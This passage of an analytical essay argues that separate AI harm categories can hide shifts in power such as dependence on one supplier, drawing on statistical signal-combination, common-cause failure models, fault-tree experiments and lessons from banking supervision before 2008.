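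Anyone who assessed the tool's mistakes as an isolated risk would expect a steady rate of damaging errors and miss this loop. Pilditch concludes that the connections between structural risks both hide and amplify them. The mechanism is plausible, although Pilditch illustrates it with an invented organisation rather than measurements from a real one.

Tests of individual AI models have a similar limitation. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of monoculture, in which one or a few models dominate and their subtle flaws appear everywhere. Nobody could predict the combined effect by examining one model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) adds cases in which several models fail together, or in which platforms, police forces or financial institutions build AI into their operations. It argues that the EU AI Act's interpretation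 of systemic risk is too narrow to cover combinations of AI and platforms.

A shift in power can even look like progress to a team that measures only misalignment. In *Misalignment or misuse*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider future AI systems that are better than people at almost all intellectual work. If developers make such a system do what its owners want, it is less likely to pursue harmful goals of its own, but it also becomes a more reliable tool that a few owners could use to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although other approaches could in principle avoid this.

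Sometimes the checks in each harm category find nothing to report. Staff who checked the monopoly supplier's scan-reading software for bias, leaks and wrong diagnoses could have found improvements in all three areas.

Leftover categories may scatter the evidence further. The ICD has "not elsewhere classified" entries throughout, but never as a top-level category, so that unclassifiable cases do not distort the figures for any one disease too much. Bowker and Star describe this as a way of keeping the effects of uncertainty local, which makes sense for causes of death. If officials treated signs of dependence on a company the same way, they would put a few under "other" in the privacy file and a few under "other" in the employment file, and neither file would contain enough to attract attention.

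A sceptic can object that effects which occur together need not share a cause. If complaints about privacy, pay and wrong answers all rise in the same year, it may be because more people are using AI, or because a scandal has made them readier to complain. The premise that some shifts in power look like this could still be true, but a cluster of small effects is weak evidence of a shift. An investigator would also want to know whether the effects involve the same supplier, whether they began after people came to depend on it, and whether customers who could easily leave avoided them.

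Looking at the categories together may also reveal less risk than the separate reports suggest, for instance if three teams each counted the same problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that ignoring interactions between factors can lead assessors to overestimate risk as well as underestimate it.

### Who combines the results

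Other people often combine the results even if no official has to. Parliaments hold inquiries, courts hear evidence on several kinds of damage in one case, and journalists and social scientists look for patterns. Kommerskollegium's analysis is an example, since a trade agency noticed a problem that runs across several areas of law. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is another. It surveyed 272 experts, who rated risks category by category, but many explained their ratings by pointing to structural causes that cut across the categories, such as economies of scale in computing and feedback between commercial and political power.

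This objection is strong against the claim that nobody will notice, but weaker against the claim that nobody has the job of noticing. A journalist may investigate this year and not next, and usually cannot demand a company's internal data. A parliament can often demand evidence, but most inquiries end when the committee publishes its report. Courts have to wait for a case, and Smuha points out that EU law mostly relies on individuals who can show that their own rights were infringed. When many organisations each contribute a little to an effect, it may be impossible to say whom to sue. In an interview about Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks*, which she wrote, Heidi Lund listed "fragmented responsibilities" among the reasons why regulators find it hard to intervene.

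Smuha's remedy comes from environmental law. A factory's neighbours may not know what is in their water, and each factory may add only a little pollution, so the EU does not rely on lawsuits alone. The European Environment Agency collects and publishes independent information whether or not anyone has complained. Smuha proposes that a new or existing agency do the same for AI's effects on democracy, equality and the rule of law. Smuha admits that these effects are harder to measure than an oil spill, but researchers already compare countries by breaking the rule of law down into more concrete elements.

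Such an agency would have to decide which results to compare. Jackson and colleagues note that a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current models rest on the assumption that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. The MIT repository's 24 subdomains would give 276 pairs. Nobody could study all of these closely, so the staff would need some idea of what to look for, such as a possible shift in power.

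If a competent body regularly combined the results, it would matter much less that each harm had only one heading or that different teams had assessed the harms. So where the effects are small and scattered, the argument depends mostly on the premise that nobody combines the results. It depends on that premise almost not at all in the case of the scan-reading software, because each team would report no harm and the combined reports would still show none. Somebody would have to measure the hospitals' dependence directly to notice the change.

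### Can hide, tend to hide, designed to hide

The conclusion comes in three strengths, which need different evidence.

The weakest version of the argument is that separate categories can hide a shift in power. An invented example is enough to show that this is possible. To show that it happens, a researcher would need only one good real-world case in which every team followed its own rules and reported an acceptable result, but power shifted anyway and the people relying on the reports did not know.

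To show that separate categories tend to hide shifts in power, researchers would need comparisons. They could give the same evidence to two groups, one that reviews it under separate headings and one that reviews it as a whole, and see which group misses more. They could also compare institutions that combine their results with similar institutions that do not. A collection of failures would not be enough, because people without categories also overlook things, and a privacy specialist may notice something that a generalist would miss. Experiments on attention and the history of bank supervision provide some comparative evidence.

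In the strongest version of the argument, somebody designed the categories to hide the shift. Supporting this requires evidence of intent, such as drafts, minutes or lobbying records showing that somebody chose or rejected a heading for that purpose. Evidence that a company benefits from the categories is not enough. The motive is plausible, since AI companies write their own safety frameworks and some would not welcome scrutiny of their market position. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, argues that concentrated power lets dominant companies shape how the public and policymakers think about AI. That makes deliberate concealment more credible, but does not show that it happened in any particular framework.

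Bowker and Star's history is a reason to be cautious about inferring intent. The original ICD had about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the large census sheets of the time. Bowker and Star blame some of the damage that classifications do on inertia and on systems too complex for anyone to manage, though they also describe designers who built their politics into a system. Apartheid officials openly classified people by race to decide where they could live and work.

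The main authors who make this argument about AI don't claim that anyone hid the shift in power deliberately, either. Kommerskollegium attributes the gap in EU law to legal and institutional constraints. Kasirzadeh suggests that researchers on existential and social risks drifted apart because they began with different kinds of AI system in mind and often hold different worldviews. The MIT team added power to its headings after trying to classify real entries, which a team that wanted to hide it would be unlikely to do.

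Bowker and Star argue that every category favours some point of view and silences another. They call this inescapable and dangerous, but not bad in itself. If they are right, the weakest version of the conclusion is close to a truism about classification. It is still worth stating because a reader who sees a row of acceptable results may easily forget it.

### Hiding and openly leaving out

A document that says it does not cover power is not hiding anything. Jackson and colleagues limit their paper to catastrophic misuse, mainly cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and to parts of the risk of losing control of AI. A footnote excludes labour displacement and algorithmic bias, so readers know to look elsewhere for those subjects, just as readers of Shah and colleagues' safety paper know that it leaves structural risks to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that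 company frameworks tend to focus on a subset of risks. A narrow focus is often sensible, because a team that tests whether a model can help build a weapon may have no expertise in market power.

A framework that leaves out a shift in power hides it when readers believe that somebody has checked for one and found nothing to worry about. This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a company explains in its technical report that it tested only for risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons. It then announces in a press release that the model has passed its safety assessment, and a minister who reads only the press release tells parliament that the risks are acceptable. The people relying on the result don't know how limited the assessment was, even though the company published that information.

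Honest omissions, each defensible on its own, can also add up to a gap. An AI company may leave market power to competition authorities, a competition authority may leave political influence to election regulators, and an election regulator may leave everything that happens between elections to other bodies. To show that a gap exists, critics have to examine what all these policies cover together, because a framework that omits power may be supplemented by others that address it.

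### Would a category for power help?

Kommerskollegium wants the EU to explicitly recognise collective societal risks as a risk category. This is a slightly odd remedy for risks that fall between categories, because if separate categories are the problem, adding another may just create a new silo. The same difficulty would arise with a category for power.

Bowker and Star describe how doctors stopped diagnosing hysteria and instead divided the patients who would have received that diagnosis among many other categories. Those patients then had no reason to see the same doctors or learn from each other. The old diagnosis, for all its faults, had brought people together. A heading for power in a risk framework could do the same for a hospital that cannot change its software supplier and a newspaper that depends on one company's search results, which might otherwise never discover that they have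 a similar problem.

Before researchers at the University of Iowa began to list what nurses do, hospital records showed little of their work. "We were just thrown in with the cost of the room," one nurse said. The researchers defined 336 interventions, from epidural pain relief to helping patients cough, and later added more than 50 others. Hospitals could then compare nursing work and plan for it. This benefited nurses, but the designers knew that managers could also use the list to monitor them more closely and take tasks away from them.

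A category for power could have similar drawbacks. Officials who record which organisations depend on which suppliers will need a lot of commercial information, which would give those officials some power too. Companies might also learn to keep their market share just below the level that triggers an investigation. Still, a team responsible for this category could look for dependence directly, as the case of the scan-reading software requires.

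A new risk category may not come with the same tools as the older ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists "Social Cognition and Structural Risks" as one of its key risks, alongside misuse and crime. For misuse, the capabilities it selects as relevant include adversarial testing, incident reporting and continuous monitoring. For structural risks, it selects clear boundaries of responsibility, public participation and capacity building, and acknowledges that long-term impact assessment still needs work. These lists are not exhaustive, and some capabilities may help with several risks. But officials with only the capabilities listed for structural risks would find it hard to detect a shift in power, let alone stop one.

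A separate team for power would also miss the scattered effects if it saw only its own files. A leak of personal data would still go to the privacy team, even if it happened because customers had no other supplier to turn to. The privacy team might even stop asking about dependence, assuming the power team had dealt with it.

Another approach is to treat power as a condition that contributes to many harms. *Expert Assessment* lists concentrated power among the "structural conditions" behind environmental risks, and argues that those with the most influence over AI development have strong incentives to resist environmental regulation. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes a more general scheme, with separate taxonomies for harms and for sources of risk. It criticises the MIT repository for listing causes, such as failures of AI systems, alongside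 harms.

Power belongs among both the sources of risk and the harms. A monopoly may create risk by letting a supplier neglect security, and it also harms customers by leaving them no alternative. Someone who lists the monopoly only as a source of risk may overlook it when no further harm follows. If they list it only as a harm, they may miss its connection to a leak caused by the neglected security.

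The 272 experts' explanations included the worry that AI could weaken several checks on the powerful at once, such as workers withholding their labour, consumers taking their money elsewhere and citizens voting. Labour, competition and election specialists would normally hold the evidence on these checks, so a team responsible for power might have to look across all three fields. A category for power would solve much of the problem if its staff had their own measures of dependence and were both entitled and required to read the other teams' findings. Without that access, they would report only on their own part of the evidence, as the other teams do.

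## A worked example: five weak signals judged apart and together

A team with access to the other teams' files still has to decide how to interpret them. Five reports that each describe a rise too small to worry about may reflect five unimportant problems or one important one. The examples in this section use simple arithmetic and invented numbers to show how strong the reports are as evidence when combined, and how much that strength depends on whether they are related.

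### Five small rises

Suppose a regulator has five teams, each tracking one quarterly figure: privacy complaints, complaints of unfair treatment, reports of misleading content, pay disputes and security breaches. The privacy team normally gets about 100 complaints a quarter, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies by chance) of 10. This quarter it gets 112, which is 1.2 standard deviations above normal, or z = 1.2.

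If nothing has changed, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large in about 12% of quarters. This figure is the p-value, which is one-sided because the team is looking only for rises. The team raises an alarm when p is below 5%, which would take 117 complaints, so it reports nothing unusual. The other four teams also find z = 1.2 and report nothing unusual.

Stouffer's method combines such results by adding the z-scores and dividing by the square root of how many there are. Here the sum is 5 × 1.2 = 6, and 6/√5 = 2.68. If nothing had changed in any category, a combined score this high would occur in only about 0.4% of quarters, or once in nearly 70 years. The method divides by √5 rather than 5 because independent chance variations partly cancel out. In a typical quarter some figures are a little high and others a little low, so all five are rarely high at once.

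Ronald Fisher made this point in 1932 about sets of tests in which few or none are significant individually, and Viechtbauer and Cinar (2022) quote him in *The poolr Package for Combining Independent and Dependent p Values*. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) applies the method to several signals of disease from the same region to give early warning of outbreaks.

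If the regulator tried to get the same benefit by telling each team to raise an alarm at z = 1.2, at least one team would raise a false alarm in 46% of quarters in which nothing had changed (1 − 0.885⁵), and people would soon start ignoring the alarms.

The combined score tests the hypothesis that nothing has changed in any category, so a high score is evidence that at least one figure has really risen, not that all five have. It is also poor at detecting a large change in a single category. When Viechtbauer and Cinar simulated ten tests with a real effect in only one, Stouffer's method detected it 22% of the time, while checking the smallest p-value, corrected for the number of tests, detected it 59% of the time. If the regulator's security team found z = 3 and the other four teams found 0, the security team would be right to raise an alarm, but the combined score would be only 3/√5 = 1.34,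 with p about 9%. The regulator should therefore keep the separate tests and add the combined one.

In Stouffer's method, improvements in some categories also cancel out deterioration in others. If every figure improved, as could happen with the scan-reading software, the combined score would be negative and would make the situation look even better than the separate reports did.

### When the errors are related

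All of this assumed that the chance variations in the five figures were independent, but they probably would not be. If the regulator introduced a simpler complaints form, for example, people might report more of everything, and all five figures would rise without any increase in harm.

Viechtbauer and Cinar describe a version of Stouffer's method that allows for related errors. The numerator is still 6, but the denominator is larger because related errors cancel out less. Each of the five scores contributes 1 to the variance of the sum, and each of the ten pairs adds twice its correlation. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 5 + (10 × 2 × 0.5) = 15. The combined score is 6/√15 = 1.55, with p about 6%, and the regulator raises no alarm. A correction by Hartung, which *Combine and Conquer* (2024) uses to detect unfamiliar data in machine learning, gives the same denominator.

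| Correlation between errors | Combined z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.68 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 6.1% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 11.5% |

With a correlation of 1, the five teams are in effect measuring the same thing five times, so the combined score is no better than one team's. The alarm stops sounding once the correlation reaches about 0.42.

So the regulator needs a good estimate of the correlation, and may not have one. With five years of quarterly figures, an estimate of 0.5 for any one pair of signals would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. The figures should also come from before the suspected change. A real shift that raised all five signals would make them move together, so a correction based on figures from during the shift would discount some of the evidence for it.

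### Five harms with a common cause

Related errors make the evidence weaker. Related harms make the danger greater, even if each is as likely as before.

Take five harms, each with a 10% chance of happening in a given year, in a society that can cope with two at once but not three. The 10% is for easy arithmetic; the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave probabilities for actual AI risks. If the harms are independent, the chances of three or more are:

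- Exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%, because there are ten ways to choose three harms out of five.
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%.
- All five: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%.

The total is about 0.9%, or roughly one year in 117.

Now suppose the harms have a common cause, such as a shared supplier that cuts corners in 10% of years. In those years each harm has a 55% chance of happening, and in other years 5%. Each harm is still 10% likely overall, because (0.1 × 0.55) + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.10. A team that studied only its own harm would see no difference in how often it happened.

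When the cause is present, the same calculation with 0.55 in place of 0.1 gives a 59.3% chance of three or more harms. When it is absent, the chance is 0.12%. The overall chance is (0.1 × 59.3%) + (0.9 × 0.12%), or about 6%, which is seven times the figure for independent harms.

| Harms in one year | Independent | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 69.8% |
| One | 32.8% | 19.5% |
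| Two | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| Three or more | 0.9% | 6.0% |

The common cause also makes years with no harm more frequent, so this society would look safer than the other one much of the time. The danger might not show in its record for a long while. If each year is independent of the last, there is a 54% chance of going ten years without three harms in the same year.

Someone who knew these odds could learn a lot from the other teams' files. An official who knows only that there has been a serious leak should put the chance that the supplier is cutting corners at 55%. That chance falls to about 6% if none of the other four harms happened, and rises to 97% if exactly two of them did.

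Nuclear engineers have used a similar model for decades. Atwood (1980), in *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, describes William Vesely's version, in which components sometimes fail individually and sometimes suffer a shared shock that gives each the same chance of failing. In one reactor report, 96 control rods had failed to insert fully, and the reporter suggested that oil had leaked past 96 independent seals. Atwood did not believe that so many seals had leaked independently, and assumed a common cause that the reporter had not recognised. Reports of a single leaking seal were harder to interpret, because the leak might be an isolated fault or the only visible effect of a shared one.

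Safety limits for individual items can miss this kind of danger. Darby (2011), in *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation*, considered 1,000 American nuclear weapons, each with an acceptable 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, about 100 will fail, and the chance of 130 or more failures is 0.13%. If one defect would disable all of them, there is a 10% chance that none will work, although each weapon still meets its limit. Darby's solution was to limit how many could fail together, so a defect that more than 100 of the weapons might share would call for a detailed investigation even if each weapon met its limit.

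The same reasoning applies to safeguards for AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, nine of the techniques add no protection, and the chance that all ten fail is still 10%.

How closely real AI harms are related is much less clear. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by an AI insurance company, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that three AI developers hold over 80% of the market for the models on which others build. A flaw in one developer's models might still not reach every customer, because developers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup from another developer. Analysts who want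 to include such details can use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* also describes copulas, functions that separate how likely each event is from how strongly the events depend on one another. The invented example makes the same separation by keeping the probability of each harm at 10% and changing only the dependence.

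### When losses add and when they do not

A common cause does not necessarily raise the average loss. If each harm costs £1 billion and has a 10% chance of happening each year, its expected loss is £100 million a year, and the five together have an expected loss of £500 million, whether they are independent or share a cause. A common cause produces more years with no loss and more years with very large losses, which balance out in the average. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that expected losses can be added without assuming independence, provided that no loss is counted twice.

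A finance ministry that cared only about the long-run average could therefore add up five separate estimates and get the right answer. This is a reason to let specialists work separately, but a weak one if the society cannot recover from a year in which three of the harms occur.

The separate estimates are wrong if one harm changes the size of another. Suppose each harm costs twice as much when three or more happen together, because the emergency services are overstretched. The expected total rises to about £526 million if the harms are independent, and to about £712 million with the common cause. The five expected losses still add up to the total, but with the common cause each is about £142 million, not £100 million. A team could not calculate its own loss correctly without knowing about the other four harms.

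In a real example from banking, *Towards the integrated measurement and management of market and credit risk* (Hartmann, Kwast and Praet, 2009) reports that some foreign-currency loans in Austria were 1.5 to 7.5 times as risky as the sum of their separately measured risks. In other cases, adding the risks overstated the total.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish a common cause from propagation, in which one failure leads to another. A power cut that stops the phones working is propagation, whereas a storm that brings down both the power lines and the phone masts is a common cause. The remedies differ, because backup batteries for the masts would keep the phones working in the first case but not the second. An analyst cannot tell from the table of harms per year which of the two is happening, because either can make several harms coincide.

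### What the arithmetic cannot show

Neither example is evidence that a common cause exists. Five unrelated problems that happened to get worse in the same quarter would also give a combined score of 2.68, and the second example assumes a common cause to show what would follow.

The arithmetic also does not show the cause. The formulas contain no term for power, and a recession, a flaw in a popular model or a new wave of criminals could produce the same numbers.

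The rises may not be rises in harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) points out that raw incident counts combine how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use does harm. The paper uses the AI Incident Database to estimate the number of conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The estimate rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, but three of the twelve matching entries for 2025 were composite accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, and these probably explain most of the increase. Another study of the database, *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), found that coverage depends heavily on what the English-language media consider surprising or controversial. If all five of the regulator's figures came from a source like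 this, their errors could easily be correlated enough that the five rises together would no longer justify alarm.

Growing use can have a similar effect. Trout and colleagues combined several rough measures and estimated that, from 2023 to 2025, AI incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80%. They had only three years of data from very mixed sources, but the estimate shows how all five of the regulator's counts could rise while AI became safer to use.

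Dividing by use would correct for this, but it could also remove a sign of dependence. A hospital that sends ten times as many scans to the same software may have fewer errors per scan and still find it much harder to change supplier.

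## Evidence from psychology and bank supervision

A calculation can include only the figures that somebody has collected. If a framework has no heading for dependence on a supplier, no team will count it, and readers of the reports will have to notice the omission themselves. Psychologists have studied how well people notice such omissions, mostly using lists unrelated to AI.

### Why a car won't start

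A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, much as a taxonomy sorts harms. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) examined what happens when the tree is incomplete. The three psychologists described the main experiment again in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many delays had each cause. One group of 93 students saw a full tree, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees missing three of the six named branches. All the students read a warning in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

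Students with the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief. When those three branches were missing, students should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed 14%.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that would match the full tree |
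|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the remaining branches. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% in the first of these groups. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. If officials react to AI frameworks in the same way, an incomplete list could make them underestimate the total risk and misjudge what it consists of.

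Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same tree moved about a sixth. But the mechanics still gave that category less than half of what they should have.

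The "correct" shares are estimates from people who saw the full tree, not figures from breakdown records. Those people may have overrated mischief because the tree listed it. The experiment shows that the list affected the estimates, but not which estimates were more accurate.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the low estimates. The first is availability, the tendency to judge something as likely if examples come to mind easily. A reader who sees no ignition branch may not think of spark plugs. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. Someone might put a loose wire under "battery" when it should go under "other". The third is credibility. Readers may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

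Availability was a broad problem, and any ambiguity the tree's designers could not remove made it worse. Credibility explained none of the error, although people did have clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like. This suggests that telling readers a framework's list is incomplete will not solve the problem. The students in the original experiment had read such a warning and still missed most of what was left out.

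Other results from the same research support using detailed categories. When the psychologists split a branch in two, for instance by separating the distributor from the rest of the ignition system, people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems. Adding detail within a branch made little difference. The MIT repository puts power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits under one subdomain. Giving each its own heading would probably make both seem more important, but a longer description of the combined heading might not. Framework designers could exaggerate almost any risk in the same way, by dividing it up.

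These experiments are therefore good evidence that a missing heading matters, and fairly good evidence that adding one helps. They are weaker evidence about a shift in power whose effects fall under existing headings. In the full tree, cold weather appeared once as a reason for a weak battery and again as a reason for thick engine oil. The students estimated the share of failures for each branch, but not for cold weather, so the results do not show whether they would have noticed its total effect.

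### Lists of AI harms

A direct test would give several groups the same AI system to assess, let only some use a taxonomy, and compare how many noticed a shift in power. No such experiment seems to have been published. *AI LEGO* (2025), for example, compared three tools for identifying harms, but even the simplest, a shared document, came with a harm framework.

The closest experiment varied the list of risks people started from. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams. Five randomly chosen teams received a report of risks that AI practitioners had identified for a chatbot companion. The other six received the same number of risks from a simulation in which language models played people such as parents, pharmacists and policymakers. Every team then worked through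 three rounds of consequences, asking each time what would happen next.

Both groups of teams listed an average of 5.2 immediate consequences, but the teams with the simulated list then found more indirect ones. They averaged 21.1 risks overall, compared with 15.6 for the other teams. They listed more socioeconomic and environmental harms (5.6 per team, compared with 2.4) but fewer privacy and security harms (1.0, compared with 1.5). With so few teams, one or two unusually productive teams could account for much of the difference. Still, the result fits the fault-tree experiments, since what people read first seems to have influenced what they found later.

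People can also focus narrowly without a taxonomy. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to describe the possible benefits and harms of a health application. Some answered immediately, some first read short stories about how such systems might help or hurt people, and a third group also discussed the stories with simulated experts. The researchers then sorted the answers into 17 types of harm.

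Among people who had read no stories, 79.1% of the harms were of three types: worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and privacy violations. Political and civic harms, which are probably the closest of the 17 types to a shift in power, appeared only after discussion. The stories may have supplied some of the ideas, and the two coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the harms. But the people who had read no stories were not shown any harm categories, so categories cannot explain why they overlooked political harms. People using a framework might still overlook these harms if its headings were removed.

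Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, held ten workshops with 54 people. Some participants used an AI tool that could suggest risks, group ideas and tag them with DeepMind's categories. When assessing a chatbot companion, teams with the tool listed 48% more impacts. The researchers also noticed that the risks people thought of themselves were more systemic and longer-term than the tool's suggestions, which were mostly about what the model could do. Because the tool did several jobs at once, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the categories from that of the suggestions.

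*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) studied people who probe language models for harmful behaviour. One participant considered a set of test questions representative because it included examples from every category in a published taxonomy. That inference is risky if the taxonomy has gaps. The study also noted that choosing categories in advance keeps the tests close to the research goals.

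People may be more likely to identify what a scheme lacks if they are asked directly. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) gave 21 people a tool that matched AI products to past incidents using eight fixed features, such as the type of technology and the intended users. The participants' feedback led the researchers to add 13 more features, including vulnerable groups, legal jurisdiction and how risks spread. The students in the fault-tree experiment had to fill in percentages, which may have given them less reason to look for omissions.

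Comparing lists from different sources can reveal gaps too. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a taxonomy from people's social media posts about AI, without consulting any expert scheme. The taxonomy fully covered 13 of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains, partly covered eight and missed three. It also included harms that the repository lacked, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

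### Banks before 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is a well-known case of specialists missing a risk to a whole system. Before the crisis, bank supervisors mainly checked whether each bank was sound. One of their main tests was whether it had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do.

A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets and £5 billion of capital, exactly the minimum of 5% of assets that its supervisor requires. It then loses £1 billion, which leaves £4 billion of capital and £99 billion of assets. To get back to 5%, it sells £19 billion of assets and repays debt with the proceeds, because £4 billion is 5% of £80 billion.

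This is prudent for one bank, but if twenty such banks make the same loss in the same week, they will try to sell £380 billion of assets at once. Prices will fall, causing further losses and forcing the banks to sell even more. A supervisor who read each bank's file separately would find that all twenty were obeying the rules.

In November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed that the financial crisis was coming. The British Academy brought together economists, bankers, regulators and officials to discuss the question, and Besley and Hennessy (2009) summarised the answers in a letter to the Queen, *The Global Financial Crisis*. One major bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but most risk calculations covered only "slices of financial activity". They wrote, "Everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly on its own merit." People may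 have been right to judge the individual risks small, but the risk to the system was vast, and no single authority was responsible for the connections between them.

An official British review reached a similar conclusion. In 2009 Adair Turner, who chaired the Financial Services Authority, found that the authority had concentrated on individual firms and the Bank of England on monetary policy, and that neither had adequately analysed risks to the whole system.

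This resembles the argument about AI risk frameworks, especially the premise that nobody is responsible for combining the results. But Besley and Hennessy also reported that many people foresaw a crisis, though not its exact form, timing or severity. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, repeatedly worried that markets were underestimating risk, and the Bank of England issued many warnings, so separate supervision had not hidden the danger from everyone. The authorities also needed the will to act and suitable powers, at a time when politicians wanted light regulation and most people were benefiting from cheap credit. Even low inflation, a real success, made the economy look safer than it was.

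Progressive Economics' *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009) argued that the original letter blamed the wrong thing, and that economists had missed the crisis because their profession had become arrogant, narrow and closed-minded. If so, a committee of the same economists might have read all the banks' files and still found nothing wrong. The two explanations are compatible but call for different remedies. A committee with access to every file may still need members who disagree about what to look for.

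### Supervising the whole system

After the crisis, many governments introduced macroprudential supervision, which aims to protect the financial system as a whole. It supplements the older, microprudential kind, which aims to keep each firm sound. The United States and the European Union created bodies to watch for risks across their financial systems, and Britain gave the job to a new Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England.

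These supervisors look at how much banks have lent to one another, whether many hold the same assets, and whether lending across the economy is growing too fast. Stress tests estimate how all the large banks would fare in the same hypothetical recession. Supervisors can require banks to hold extra capital in good times and relax the requirement in bad times, so that fewer banks have to sell assets at once, as in the example above.

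Bank supervisors can limit the total amount of something that would be harmless in small quantities. In 2014, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income should make up no more than 15% of lenders' new mortgages. Any one of those loans might be safe, but a country with too many of them could be in trouble if incomes fell.

How well this works is less certain. From 2000, Spain required its banks to build up reserves in good years, well before most countries did anything similar, but it still had a severe banking crisis. Its banks might have done worse without the reserves, so the case shows only that such measures can be insufficient. The British Academy's *Financial and economic horizon-scanning* describes a second forum, held in December 2009, on whether British institutions could build a better early warning system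 at all.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Bank supervisors can combine reports much more easily than people who track AI harms. Banks record what they own and owe in money, so supervisors can add up their assets, and one bank's loan to another appears in both banks' accounts. There is no comparable way to add a leaked medical record, a wrong diagnosis and the loss of an alternative supplier. Stouffer's method can put the figures on a common scale, but a score of 1.2 for both privacy complaints and pay disputes shows only that the two rises are equally unusual and doesn't measure how bad either one is.

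A common unit did not prevent the crisis, however. Much of the information was already in pounds and dollars before 2008, and supervisors still misjudged the danger. The Austrian foreign-currency loans showed that adding up risks can give a total several times too low, even when the risks are measured in money.

Some macroprudential questions don't require a common unit of measurement. A supervisor can ask how many banks rely on the same payment system and how long they would take to replace it. Someone investigating AI could ask the same about hospitals and scan-reading software without putting a price on a wrong diagnosis. Proposals for similar oversight of AI are therefore more plausible when they involve mapping which organizations depend on the same systems than when they involve adding all harms into a single total.

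Another difference, which is harder to overcome, is that a shift in power, such as the hospitals' growing dependence on one software supplier, could happen without a collapse to prompt an inquiry. In 2008, by contrast, bank failures made it obvious that supervisors had missed something, and led governments to find out what.

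## What AI frameworks and policies cover and leave out

If a shift in power causes no collapse that would force an inquiry, people will look for the shift only if they are already worried about it or a rule requires them to. Many experts on AI risk are worried about such shifts, but most laws, codes and company policies on AI address other risks, possibly for reasons that have little to do with siloed harm categories.

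### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2026, provides the most detailed evidence of expert opinion. It reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

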